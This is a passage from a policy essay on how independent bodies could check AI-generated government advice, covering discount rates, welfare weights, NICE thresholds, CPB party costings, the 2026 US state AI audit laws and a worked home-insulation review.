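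| A rule that uses the number | Congress's budget rules | A rule for the cost, but none for the rest |

The King's Fund's *What's your problem, social care?* describes several competing views of the problem, the first being that people pay for social care but not for health care. It also argues that any solution has to look decades ahead. According to the Casey Commission's *Baroness Casey* (2026), records are poor partly because England has about 19,000 care employers and, unlike the rest of the UK, no compulsory register of care workers. A government that adopted the AI system's plan might therefore never find out whether care had improved.

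A scoring body could still score parts of the plan. The government pays only for people with the greatest needs and the least money. The Health Foundation's *Social care reform must be a priority for the next government* estimates that one in seven people aged 65 and over faces care costs above £100,000. In 2024 the foundation costed three alternatives, and Ekklesia gives the extra annual cost of each by 2035/36: £3.5 billion for an £86,000 cap on what anyone has to pay, about £7 billion for free personal care like Scotland's, and £17 billion for a comprehensive service like the NHS.

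A budget office could check all three estimates, but a minister couldn't use them alone to decide which option is best, because each option has different benefits. A cap mostly protects people with enough savings or property to lose, while free personal care helps many more people with part of their bills. In a later analysis, the Health Foundation says the options depend on "political choices" about public spending and about how much responsibility individuals should bear. Its polling with Ipsos found strong public support for reform but no consensus on how to pay for it (Health Foundation (2026)).

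Other countries' experience doesn't settle the question either. According to the Nuffield Trust's *A new contract for social care*, Denmark provides care free to everyone who needs it, except for accommodation in care homes, while New Zealand makes care at home free. Researchers can find out what each arrangement costs and who benefits, but not how much a family ought to pay.

### A benefit 40 years away

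Values can also decide the answer when a proposal looks entirely numerical. Suppose a measure costs $100 million now and yields $500 million in 40 years. To compare the two sums, analysts discount the later one:

value today = $500 million / (1 + r)^40

Here r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of waiting. At 3 percent, the future benefit is worth about $153 million today, so the measure is a good investment. At 7 percent, it is worth about $33 million, and the measure loses two-thirds of its cost. The measure breaks even at about 4.1 percent.

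Governments have used or considered a wide range of rates:

| Rate | Origin | Value today of $500 million in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Upper US rate for regulations, 2003 guidance | $33 million |
| 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | Current UK guidance | $133 million |
| 3% | Lower US rate for regulations, 2003 guidance | $153 million |
| 3%, then 2.5% after year 30 | Proposal for the UK, 2026 | $161 million |
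| 2% | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn | $226 million |

Under the 2003 US guidance, agencies should use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent (American Action Forum, *Comments for the Record*). An agency that follows it would have to report that this measure passes at one rate and fails at the other.

The UK Treasury builds its rate from four parts in the Green Book, its guide to appraising public projects:

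r = δ + μg + L

The first term, δ, is the preference for having benefits sooner simply because they are sooner, and the Treasury sets it at 0.5 percent. The expected growth of consumption per person, g, is 2 percent. The Treasury multiplies g by μ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people become richer, and sets μ at 1. An allowance for catastrophic and other unpredictable risks, L, adds 1 percent, bringing the total to 3.5 percent.

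The 2 percent growth rate is a forecast, so evidence can show that it is wrong. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, recommends lowering it to 1.5 percent because growth has slowed. Evidence is much less help with δ. Some economists and philosophers think δ should be zero because a child born in 2066 matters as much as one born today.

The Treasury also has some room to choose μ. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites plausible estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0. At 1.5, the discount rate would be 4.5 percent. Applied for all 40 years, that rate would reduce the $500 million to $86 million, and the measure would fail.

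### Gains to poorer households

Another choice is whose gains count for more. Plan A gives £100 million to households on average incomes, and plan B gives £45 million to households on half the average. If every pound counts equally, plan A is more than twice as good. But £100 matters more to a poor family than to a comfortable one, so analysts sometimes multiply each group's gains by a welfare weight:

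weight = (average income / household's income)^ε

The exponent ε measures aversion to inequality. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, which gives someone on half the average income a weight of about 2.4. Plan B is then worth about £107 million and ranks above plan A. With an exponent of 1, which they also consider plausible, the weight is 2, plan B is worth £90 million, and plan A ranks first again.

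Freeman and Groom found that British departments use welfare weights inconsistently. Two departments could therefore rank the same plans differently even if they agreed about who would receive the money. An AI system that had read both departments' reports might follow either department.

### Choices nobody wrote down

A checker can see a discount rate if the report states it. Other value choices are harder to find, particularly the choice of which options to compare. If an AI system compares three ways of sharing the cost of care between families and the state, every figure could be right, yet a minister might never ask about paying care workers more.

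An assessment also depends on what it counts as a benefit. The Dutch economic and environmental planning bureaus, CPB and PBL, found in *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) that the coalition agreement's plans would increase long-run employment but might make people rely more on informal care. They listed both effects without ranking them. A report that counted the new jobs but not the unpaid hours would make the same agreement look better. When a daughter gives up work to look after her father, the state may save money on care, but her loss won't appear in a departmental budget.

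Officials make choices like these too, but a minister can ask who wrote the paper and allow for that person's known views. An AI system's leanings may come from its training, or from a phrase in the instructions that nobody thought about. If many departments use the same model, their advice may all leave out the same things.

### Fiscal scores have values too

Someone could object that scoring bodies have never separated facts from values either. A dollar saved by cutting Medicaid counts the same in CBO's score as a dollar saved on office furniture. Costs that begin after the tenth year don't appear in the ten-year total. When a law leaves people without health insurance, the deficit total includes only the effect on the budget.

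The usual reply is that these choices are few, public and stable, so a legislator can learn them once and allow for them. The claims that they are few and public hold up fairly well. She can know that a score leaves out people's health and look for that information elsewhere.

Official value choices are less stable than the reply suggests, especially outside budget scoring. The 2023 edition of Circular A-4, OIRA's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, set a default discount rate of 2 percent and let agencies give extra weight to poorer households' gains, but the White House restored the 2003 edition in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). That April the budget director also replaced the 2023 manual for federal programmes with one from 1992 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The change to Circular A-4 would have cut the present value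 of a regulation's benefit 40 years away by between a third and six-sevenths, without any new evidence about the regulation's effects.

The US also uses a 7 percent rate in its accounts of regulatory costs and savings. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* argues that this doesn't favour either one, because costs can come before savings or after them. This defence is reasonable when an agency compares the cost of one rule with the savings from repealing another, but it wouldn't apply to the measure above, whose cost comes 40 years before its benefit.

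Still, anyone could see these changes, because officials published and dated them. An update to an AI system could change how it balances present and future benefits without anyone announcing it or even knowing. A checker therefore needs value choices to be public more than she needs them to stay fixed. She can check a costing reasonably well apart from its values, but an open-ended recommendation involves far too many value choices for her to allow for, and most of them are unstated.

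### Policies written to suit the score

Scores also change the policies that governments propose. US legislators often give tax cuts expiry dates to fit the budget window and the Byrd Rule's ban on adding to later deficits. Congress wrote its 2001 tax cuts to end after 2010 and most of the 2017 cuts for individuals to end after 2025. Supporters of both laws wanted a better score, and few of them thought families should pay more tax from those dates.

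British chancellors have to meet fiscal rules, and they watch the margin by which the OBR expects them to do so. In March 2025 the OBR's forecast showed that Rachel Reeves would miss her main target by £4.1 billion unless she changed policy. She announced savings that restored the margin to £9.9 billion, its level the previous October. When the OBR estimated that planned cuts to disability and sickness benefits would save less than ministers had claimed, ministers added further cuts, so people claiming those benefits lost money partly because of a revised forecast.

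Chancellors don't always protect the margin. John Healey let it fall from £23.6 billion to £15 billion in October 2026, after conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). The OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026) calls the remaining margin small relative to the risks around the forecast. Redesigning a benefit to meet a particular margin makes little sense when the next forecast could easily change that margin by more than the redesign saves.

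A scoring rule does impose some discipline. Without one, Reeves might have borrowed more and left a later chancellor to find the money. But people who design policy for a score have a reason to move costs to where the scorer doesn't count them. With AI, they could try thousands of versions of a care plan and choose the one that just meets the spending limit, perhaps because it leaves the most work to relatives.

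### If you weigh X, then Y

An AI system could separate facts from values by making its estimates conditional. It could report that the $100 million measure is worthwhile if the discount rate is below 4.1 percent, instead of simply recommending the measure. It could also report that plan B beats plan A if the inequality exponent is above about 1.15. A checker could verify both statements without having a view on the right discount rate or exponent, and a minister could see that those were the choices she had to make.

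Conditional estimates work well with one or two value choices. With five choices and three settings for each, there are 243 possible answers, and a department could publish the one it liked. To prevent this for discount rates, Freeman and Groom recommend a single official rate for each level of risk and length of project, with no tests of other rates. For projects affecting future generations, they also recommend publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people could discuss fairness separately.

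That seems a sensible compromise for routine projects, because it stops departments from shopping for a convenient rate. But it would hide too much for the $100 million measure, whose result depends entirely on the rate. Freeman and Groom don't think a standard discount rate suits the largest and most complex projects, for which they recommend a fuller analysis of who gains and loses. The 2026 Green Book also tells decision makers not to rely on one headline figure when judging value for money, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*.

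The Dutch planning bureau, CPB, instead lets political parties supply the values. Before an election, parties can submit their proposed measures, and CPB estimates the effects on the budget, the economy and household incomes. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), the twelfth edition, covers ten parties. CPB costs the measures they submit, not their published manifestos. The previous edition, *Charted Choices 2025-2028*, compared each programme with a baseline of unchanged policy.

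CPB doesn't say which programme is best. In *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023), it advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of the differences between parties than to exact results. A voter who cares about public debt and one who cares about poverty can therefore use the same tables and reach different conclusions. This approach is probably the best existing model for AI advice on a divisive subject. A ministry could ask several parties or groups to set the goals, then have the same AI system design and cost a plan for each.

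CPB still has to decide what to measure. It began including a poverty indicator as standard in 2022, and in 2023 it raised the threshold for costing a measure from €100 million to €200 million (CPB (2023)). The comparison can therefore omit small schemes that matter a great deal to a few people.

During the 2025 campaign, the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans used CPB's poverty figures on television to attack the centre-right VVD. He said its programme would push more than 150,000 people into poverty, while his own party's would lift 170,000 out of it. Jaspers (2025), in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, thinks such numbers give voters a false sense of reality. Telling voters whom a programme would hurt is a fair use of a costing, but the attack would have been harder to make before CPB chose to publish the indicator.

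Another critic, writing in Wynia's Week (*De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA*), objects that CPB favours parties whose plans would slow growth by assuming the same underlying growth trend for every party. Supporters of dynamic estimates make the same objection to CBO's conventional scores. However, a common trend does keep speculative growth claims out of the comparison.

Parties can also choose not to have their plans costed. Only ten of the 27 parties in the October 2025 election took part, according to the Dutch site Lezerij. Geert Wilders's PVV, which had won the previous election, did not, so its voters had no costing to compare.

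### The price of a year of health

Unlike CPB, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes recommendations, but ministers now set the most important value it uses. NICE decides whether the health service in England should pay for new medicines. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health, and divides a medicine's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides.

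Until 2026, NICE generally recommended a medicine that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, its committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 they didn't consider the medicine cost-effective (DIA Global Forum, *NICE Methods Changes*, 2026). The range is now £25,000 to £35,000. A drug that costs £13,200 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs comes to £33,000 per QALY. A committee would have rejected it under the old range but could approve it under the new one, although the drug is no better than before.

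NICE says that elected governments should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. It expects the higher range to let it approve three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. NICE couldn't make the change without a direction from the health secretary, so the government proposed new regulations to allow such a direction (NICE). A checker can therefore test NICE's estimate of what a drug does without deciding what a year of health is worth.

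In practice, NICE makes exceptions. It can pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, because companies find it hard to develop and test drugs for so few patients. It also allows higher prices for some cures and for diseases linked to serious health inequalities. Each exception is defensible, but a patient with a common disease could reasonably ask why a year of her life is worth less. The government announced the new range as Britain struck a trade deal with the United States (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*), which suggests that ministers were considering more than the value of health. Voters can at least see the range and hold a minister responsible for it.

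Social care has no universally accepted equivalent of the QALY. In *Reforming the funding of long-term care for older people*, Hu, Hancock and colleagues (2025) estimated what England's planned cap and changes to means tests would cost and how they would affect different groups. Ministers could use such estimates to set weights in advance, but they would first have to agree on what to weigh.

### Can AI lay out the choice?

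The most hopeful view is that AI could make value choices easier to see. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that governing a complicated society requires expertise, which makes decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to oversee. It quotes Justice John Paul Stevens's remark about a technical case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Changing one number in a recent US air quality rule took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments.

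Caputo thinks AI could search records like these, identify the assumptions behind a decision, and explain the tradeoffs in plain language, so that elected bodies could decide between them. An opposition MP could ask the AI which assumption would have to change before free personal care looked better than a cap, which she would currently need a team of analysts to find out.

Facts and values may not separate so cleanly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* says the discount rate "reflects a normative policy choice made by the analyst". That is true of δ, but μ is harder to classify because economists estimate it partly from how people behave, while a government that uses it is also deciding how much a richer future generation's gains should count. Similarly, in social care, whether someone "needs" help to leave the house depends on her mobility,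 but also on how often we think a person ought to be able to go out.

Values also affect how much evidence is enough, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). If an AI system reports that a cheaper care plan is safe, it has accepted some chance of being wrong. How large a chance is acceptable depends on how bad it would be for frail people to go without help. Publishing the probability that the plan is safe would reduce this problem, but the system would still have made many smaller judgments about which studies to trust.

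Caputo's proposal survives these objections, because even an imperfect separation can help a minister. It is important for her to know that a plan is better only if relatives' time counts for nothing, even if the estimate of their hours includes some judgment. The more serious problem is that an AI system asked to list the tradeoffs has to choose which ones to mention. A department should therefore show the list to people who receive or provide care and ask them what is missing. The Casey Commission is already running a public consultation, and some responses may concern things that no department has measured.

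## Certifying advice or contesting it

After examining a recommendation, a checker can certify or contest it. A new body could also certify the AI system once, without checking its individual recommendations.

| | Certify the system | Certify the recommendation | Contest the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker must know | How well this version does this kind of work | That nothing important is wrong or missing | At least one thing that is wrong or doubtful |
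| Who takes the blame for a bad policy | The developer and the certifier, while the ministry says it used an approved tool | The checker, along with the ministry | The ministry, if it ignored the objection |
| What users will probably infer | That the system's advice is reliable | That they can safely act on it | That there is a problem, or that there is none if the checker published nothing |

Certifying the system is the cheapest option because one certificate covers everything the system produces. To be accurate, though, the certificate would have to name a task, such as forecasting next year's housing benefit claims, and expire when the developer updated the model. Most people will forget these conditions. If a minister truthfully announces that an approved system recommended her plan, many listeners will think the plan itself was approved.

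To certify a recommendation, the checker has to know that the system hasn't left out anything important. She usually can't know this about long-run advice from a system more capable than she is. She also has a reason to reject anything unusual, because people will remember a certified policy that failed, but few will notice a good policy that she stopped.

Contesting advice leaves the minister responsible for the decision. The main danger is that people will take a lack of objections as approval. If a body publishes objections to 20 of 100 recommendations, many people will assume the other 80 are sound, even if nobody at the body has read them.

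### What a weak certificate is worth

Suppose that 10 percent of recommendations are seriously flawed and that a checker wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. The table shows what happens to 100 recommendations if she catches 70 percent of the flawed ones, and if she catches only 20 percent.

| | Catches 70% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations certified | 81 | 81 |
| Flawed recommendations certified | 3 | 8 |
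| Flawed share of certified advice | 3.6% | 9% |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 9 | 9 |
| Flawed recommendations rejected | 7 | 2 |
| Flawed share of rejected advice | 44% | 18% |

The weaker checker reduces the share of flawed advice only from 10 to 9 percent. Legislators would find it hard to tell her from the better checker, because she issues 89 certificates, close to the better checker's 84.

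Her certificates could even do harm. Suppose legislators' staff would normally catch three of the ten flawed recommendations, so that seven get through. If the staff stop looking because they trust the certificates, eight get through.

Departments can also resubmit advice, and AI makes it very easy to rewrite. If a department can submit each recommendation up to three times, and the better checker has the same chances of error each time, the flawed share of certified advice rises from 3.6 to 6.8 percent. A checker who kept good records would keep that share lower, because she would look for the flaws she had already found.

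The body could estimate what share of mistakes it catches by planting deliberately flawed recommendations among the real ones. If it caught 35 of 50, its true rate would probably be between 57 and 83 percent, but only for mistakes like the planted ones. The people planting them can only use mistakes they understand, so the body would learn little about how well it catches the subtle errors of a very capable system.

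Objections are more informative than certificates in this example. An objection from the better checker raises the chance that a recommendation is flawed from 10 to 44 percent, and one from the weaker checker raises it to 18 percent. More than half of the objections would still be mistaken. These mistakes are tolerable if the checker publishes her reasons, because the ministry can answer them, but they would be much worse if her rejection stopped the policy.

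### The case for a verdict

Busy legislators can read a certificate in a second, but a 60-page list of objections could easily go unread. Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, argue that Congress gets plenty of expert information but has lost much of its capacity to absorb it. Congressional committees lost 35 percent of their staff between 1985 and 2015. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service alone produced 11,100 reports and other products.

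A verdict is also harder to ignore. Parliament could refuse to vote on a plan without a certificate, but it can't make a similar rule for a report that raises concerns without reaching a conclusion. Ministers would soon learn that they could welcome such reports and proceed with their plans unchanged.

These are good arguments for a short, clear signal, but the signal doesn't have to be a certificate. The checker could state her most serious objection in one sentence on the first page, and the rules could require the minister to answer a serious objection before the vote. Tudor and Warner also cite research that politicians more often use technical analysis to justify what they want to do than to appraise it, and a certificate would be well suited to justifying it.

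Some narrow certificates would be safe enough. A checker could confirm that a department had handed over all its records, or that every cited source exists and supports the claim it is cited for. The checker should avoid the word "certified", because readers would take it to cover the whole recommendation.

### What the new state laws check

Three American state laws passed in 2026 deal with independent checks on AI, but none covers policy advice. Two California laws regulate the people who audit AI systems, and an Illinois law requires large AI developers to hire an auditor.

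The first Californian law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state vouches for the auditor's expertise but explicitly doesn't endorse any AI system. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

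According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a powerful defence against some lawsuits. A later version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law does neither, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive. This retreat is sensible because under the 2025 version a certifier's mistake could have left an injured person without compensation.

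From January 2029, the second law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) will let only auditors on a public register audit the controls that state law requires for AI systems. An auditor's report must list anything within its scope that she did not assess, along with any important gaps in her evidence or access. A body that checked policy advice should copy this rule. But the auditor gives the report to the company she audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law also bans auditors from seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, which would have been much better protection.

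Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law, including their duty to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The developer pays the auditor, and although the payment can't depend on the findings, a developer that dislikes a report can presumably hire someone else the next year.

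The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. This definition would not cover a model whose advice led a government to waste $10 billion on a bad pension reform.

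The Illinois auditor can see everything she reasonably needs, but the developer can require her to read the material on company premises and restrict her from copying it or taking notes. The public gets a redacted report. Such limits may be reasonable when a leak could help someone build a weapon, but they would not work for checking policy advice, because the checker has to rerun the analysis and publish enough for others to judge her objections.

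### Bodies that could help Congress

A revived Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress defunded in 1995, would come closer to checking advice. It could examine an AI system's recommendation if a committee asked, although its traditional job was to explain what a technology might do. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that legislators need a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told", which fairly describes contesting advice.

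The old office was slow. Tudor and Warner report that by the early 1990s a typical study took 18 months and cost $500,000 in direct expenses. They would prefer a new office inside Congress that could, for example, quickly analyse the technical parts of a draft bill. Technology assessment can be faster. Germany kept its equivalent office and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer.

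Money is probably a bigger obstacle. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars, and the policy analyst Zach Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Thirty-four members of the House asked for only $6 million to restore it in the 2026 budget, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill for a new office for a congressional science and technology adviser. But in May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) reports, a House committee voted to cut GAO's funding by $200 million, about twice Graves's estimate of the office's annual cost.

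A cheaper proposal is the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH). In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson asks for $1 million to set it up with a staff of six. She works for POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. C-TECH would offer the same kind of training and wouldn't check advice, but it could still help a little, since an aide who knows how to ask a model for the best argument against a plan can raise some objections herself.

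Wilson also objects to the standard set by the acting Librarian of Congress, who said the Congressional Research Service could not tolerate a single hallucination or bad citation. She argues that no AI system can meet that standard. If she is right, a body that issued certificates would have to announce how many errors it would accept, and few politicians would want to defend that number.

### Principles for the department itself

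Only the CRAFT principles deal directly with AI policy advice, but they don't provide for an outside checker. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, set out five duties for policymakers:

- Control: decide what to use the model for, and stay able to do the work without it.
- Rigour: treat the model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources.
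- Accountability: name a person who answers for each decision the model contributes to.
- Fairness: look for groups and views that the model underrepresents, and find other sources on them.
- Transparency: disclose how the model was used, in more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it only improved the wording.

The paper follows its own advice on transparency by disclosing that a language model helped collect and synthesise its sources and drafted its summary table. Most departments could adopt these principles right away. Their weakness is that the department that wants the policy also checks the advice, and a named official may find it hard to tell her minister that a convenient answer is wrong. The principles would work better as duties that an outside body could enforce.

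### One recommendation from start to finish

Suppose a housing department's AI system recommends spending £400 million to insulate 100,000 homes, at £4,000 each. It forecasts that each household will save £500 a year on heating, so the work would pay for itself in eight years. The minister wants schemes that pay for themselves within ten years. An independent body has ten weeks to contest the recommendation before parliament votes.

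In the first week, the department hands over the exact version of the model, all its instructions, its sources and its discarded drafts. It also names the official responsible. The instructions show that somebody told the system to take its savings figure from tests on empty houses.

The review could end at this point if the department claims that the instructions are confidential advice to ministers, or if an official used a private account that kept no record. The law should let the checker read confidential material and publish her conclusions about it. If records are missing, she should publish that as an objection.

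Next, she reruns the analysis with different assumptions. The work still pays for itself in ten years if it costs £5,000 a home, but not if it costs £4,000 and households save less than £400 a year. The department has firm quotes from builders, but its only evidence for the savings is the tests on empty houses, so she concentrates on the savings.

She needs quick access to the model to do this. Wilson reports that the US House often takes more than a year to authorise a new tool, so a checker there would need permission long before the recommendation arrived.

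An economist who hasn't seen the £500 figure makes a rival estimate from the energy bills of homes insulated under an earlier scheme. He finds that these homes saved an average of £320 a year, partly because some families kept their homes warmer instead of cutting their bills. At that rate, the work takes 12.5 years to pay for itself, so the scheme fails the minister's own test, though it may still be worthwhile because warmer homes are also a benefit.

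A review that takes three people ten weeks would cost about £58,000 if each person costs £100,000 a year, which is trivial next to £400 million. Staff time is the tighter limit. The median EU fiscal institution, with 6.5 staff, could do about ten such reviews a year if it did nothing else, while a department with an AI system could produce ten recommendations in a day. The body would have to concentrate on the most expensive plans. It should also pick a few others at random, so that departments can't be sure a small scheme won't be reviewed.

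The checker's report begins with the £320 estimate and how it changes the payback time. It also lists what she didn't check, such as whether the country has enough installers and whether it would be cheaper to make landlords pay for insulation. She puts the gaps most likely to reverse the recommendation first, because a long list of disclaimers wouldn't help readers. If she has to withhold information, she describes what kind it is and why she withheld it, as the Illinois law requires of developers.

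The minister must then change the plan or explain publicly why she won't. She could properly answer by restricting the grants to the coldest homes, or by arguing that warmer homes justify a longer payback. The rules should require a specific reply to each main objection, because it isn't enough to say that the department has carefully considered the findings.

This step fails if the report arrives after the vote. When a government can't wait, parliament could pay for the first 10,000 homes and release the rest of the money once the minister has replied.

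Before the work starts, the department and the checker each record a forecast of the average saving after one winter. Suppose households save £350 compared with similar homes that weren't insulated. The department's forecast would be wrong by £150 and the checker's by £30. They could use Brier scores for probability forecasts, such as the chance that the builders finish on time. One scheme proves little, but after several years parliament would have some idea whose forecasts to trust.

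Departments will be tempted to skip the scoring, because it requires collecting thousands of energy bills after ministers have lost interest. Parliament should include the cost of scoring in the scheme's budget from the start. Even then, some of the checker's most influential objections will never be scored, because if the minister cancels the scheme in response to the report, nobody will find out how much those households would have saved.
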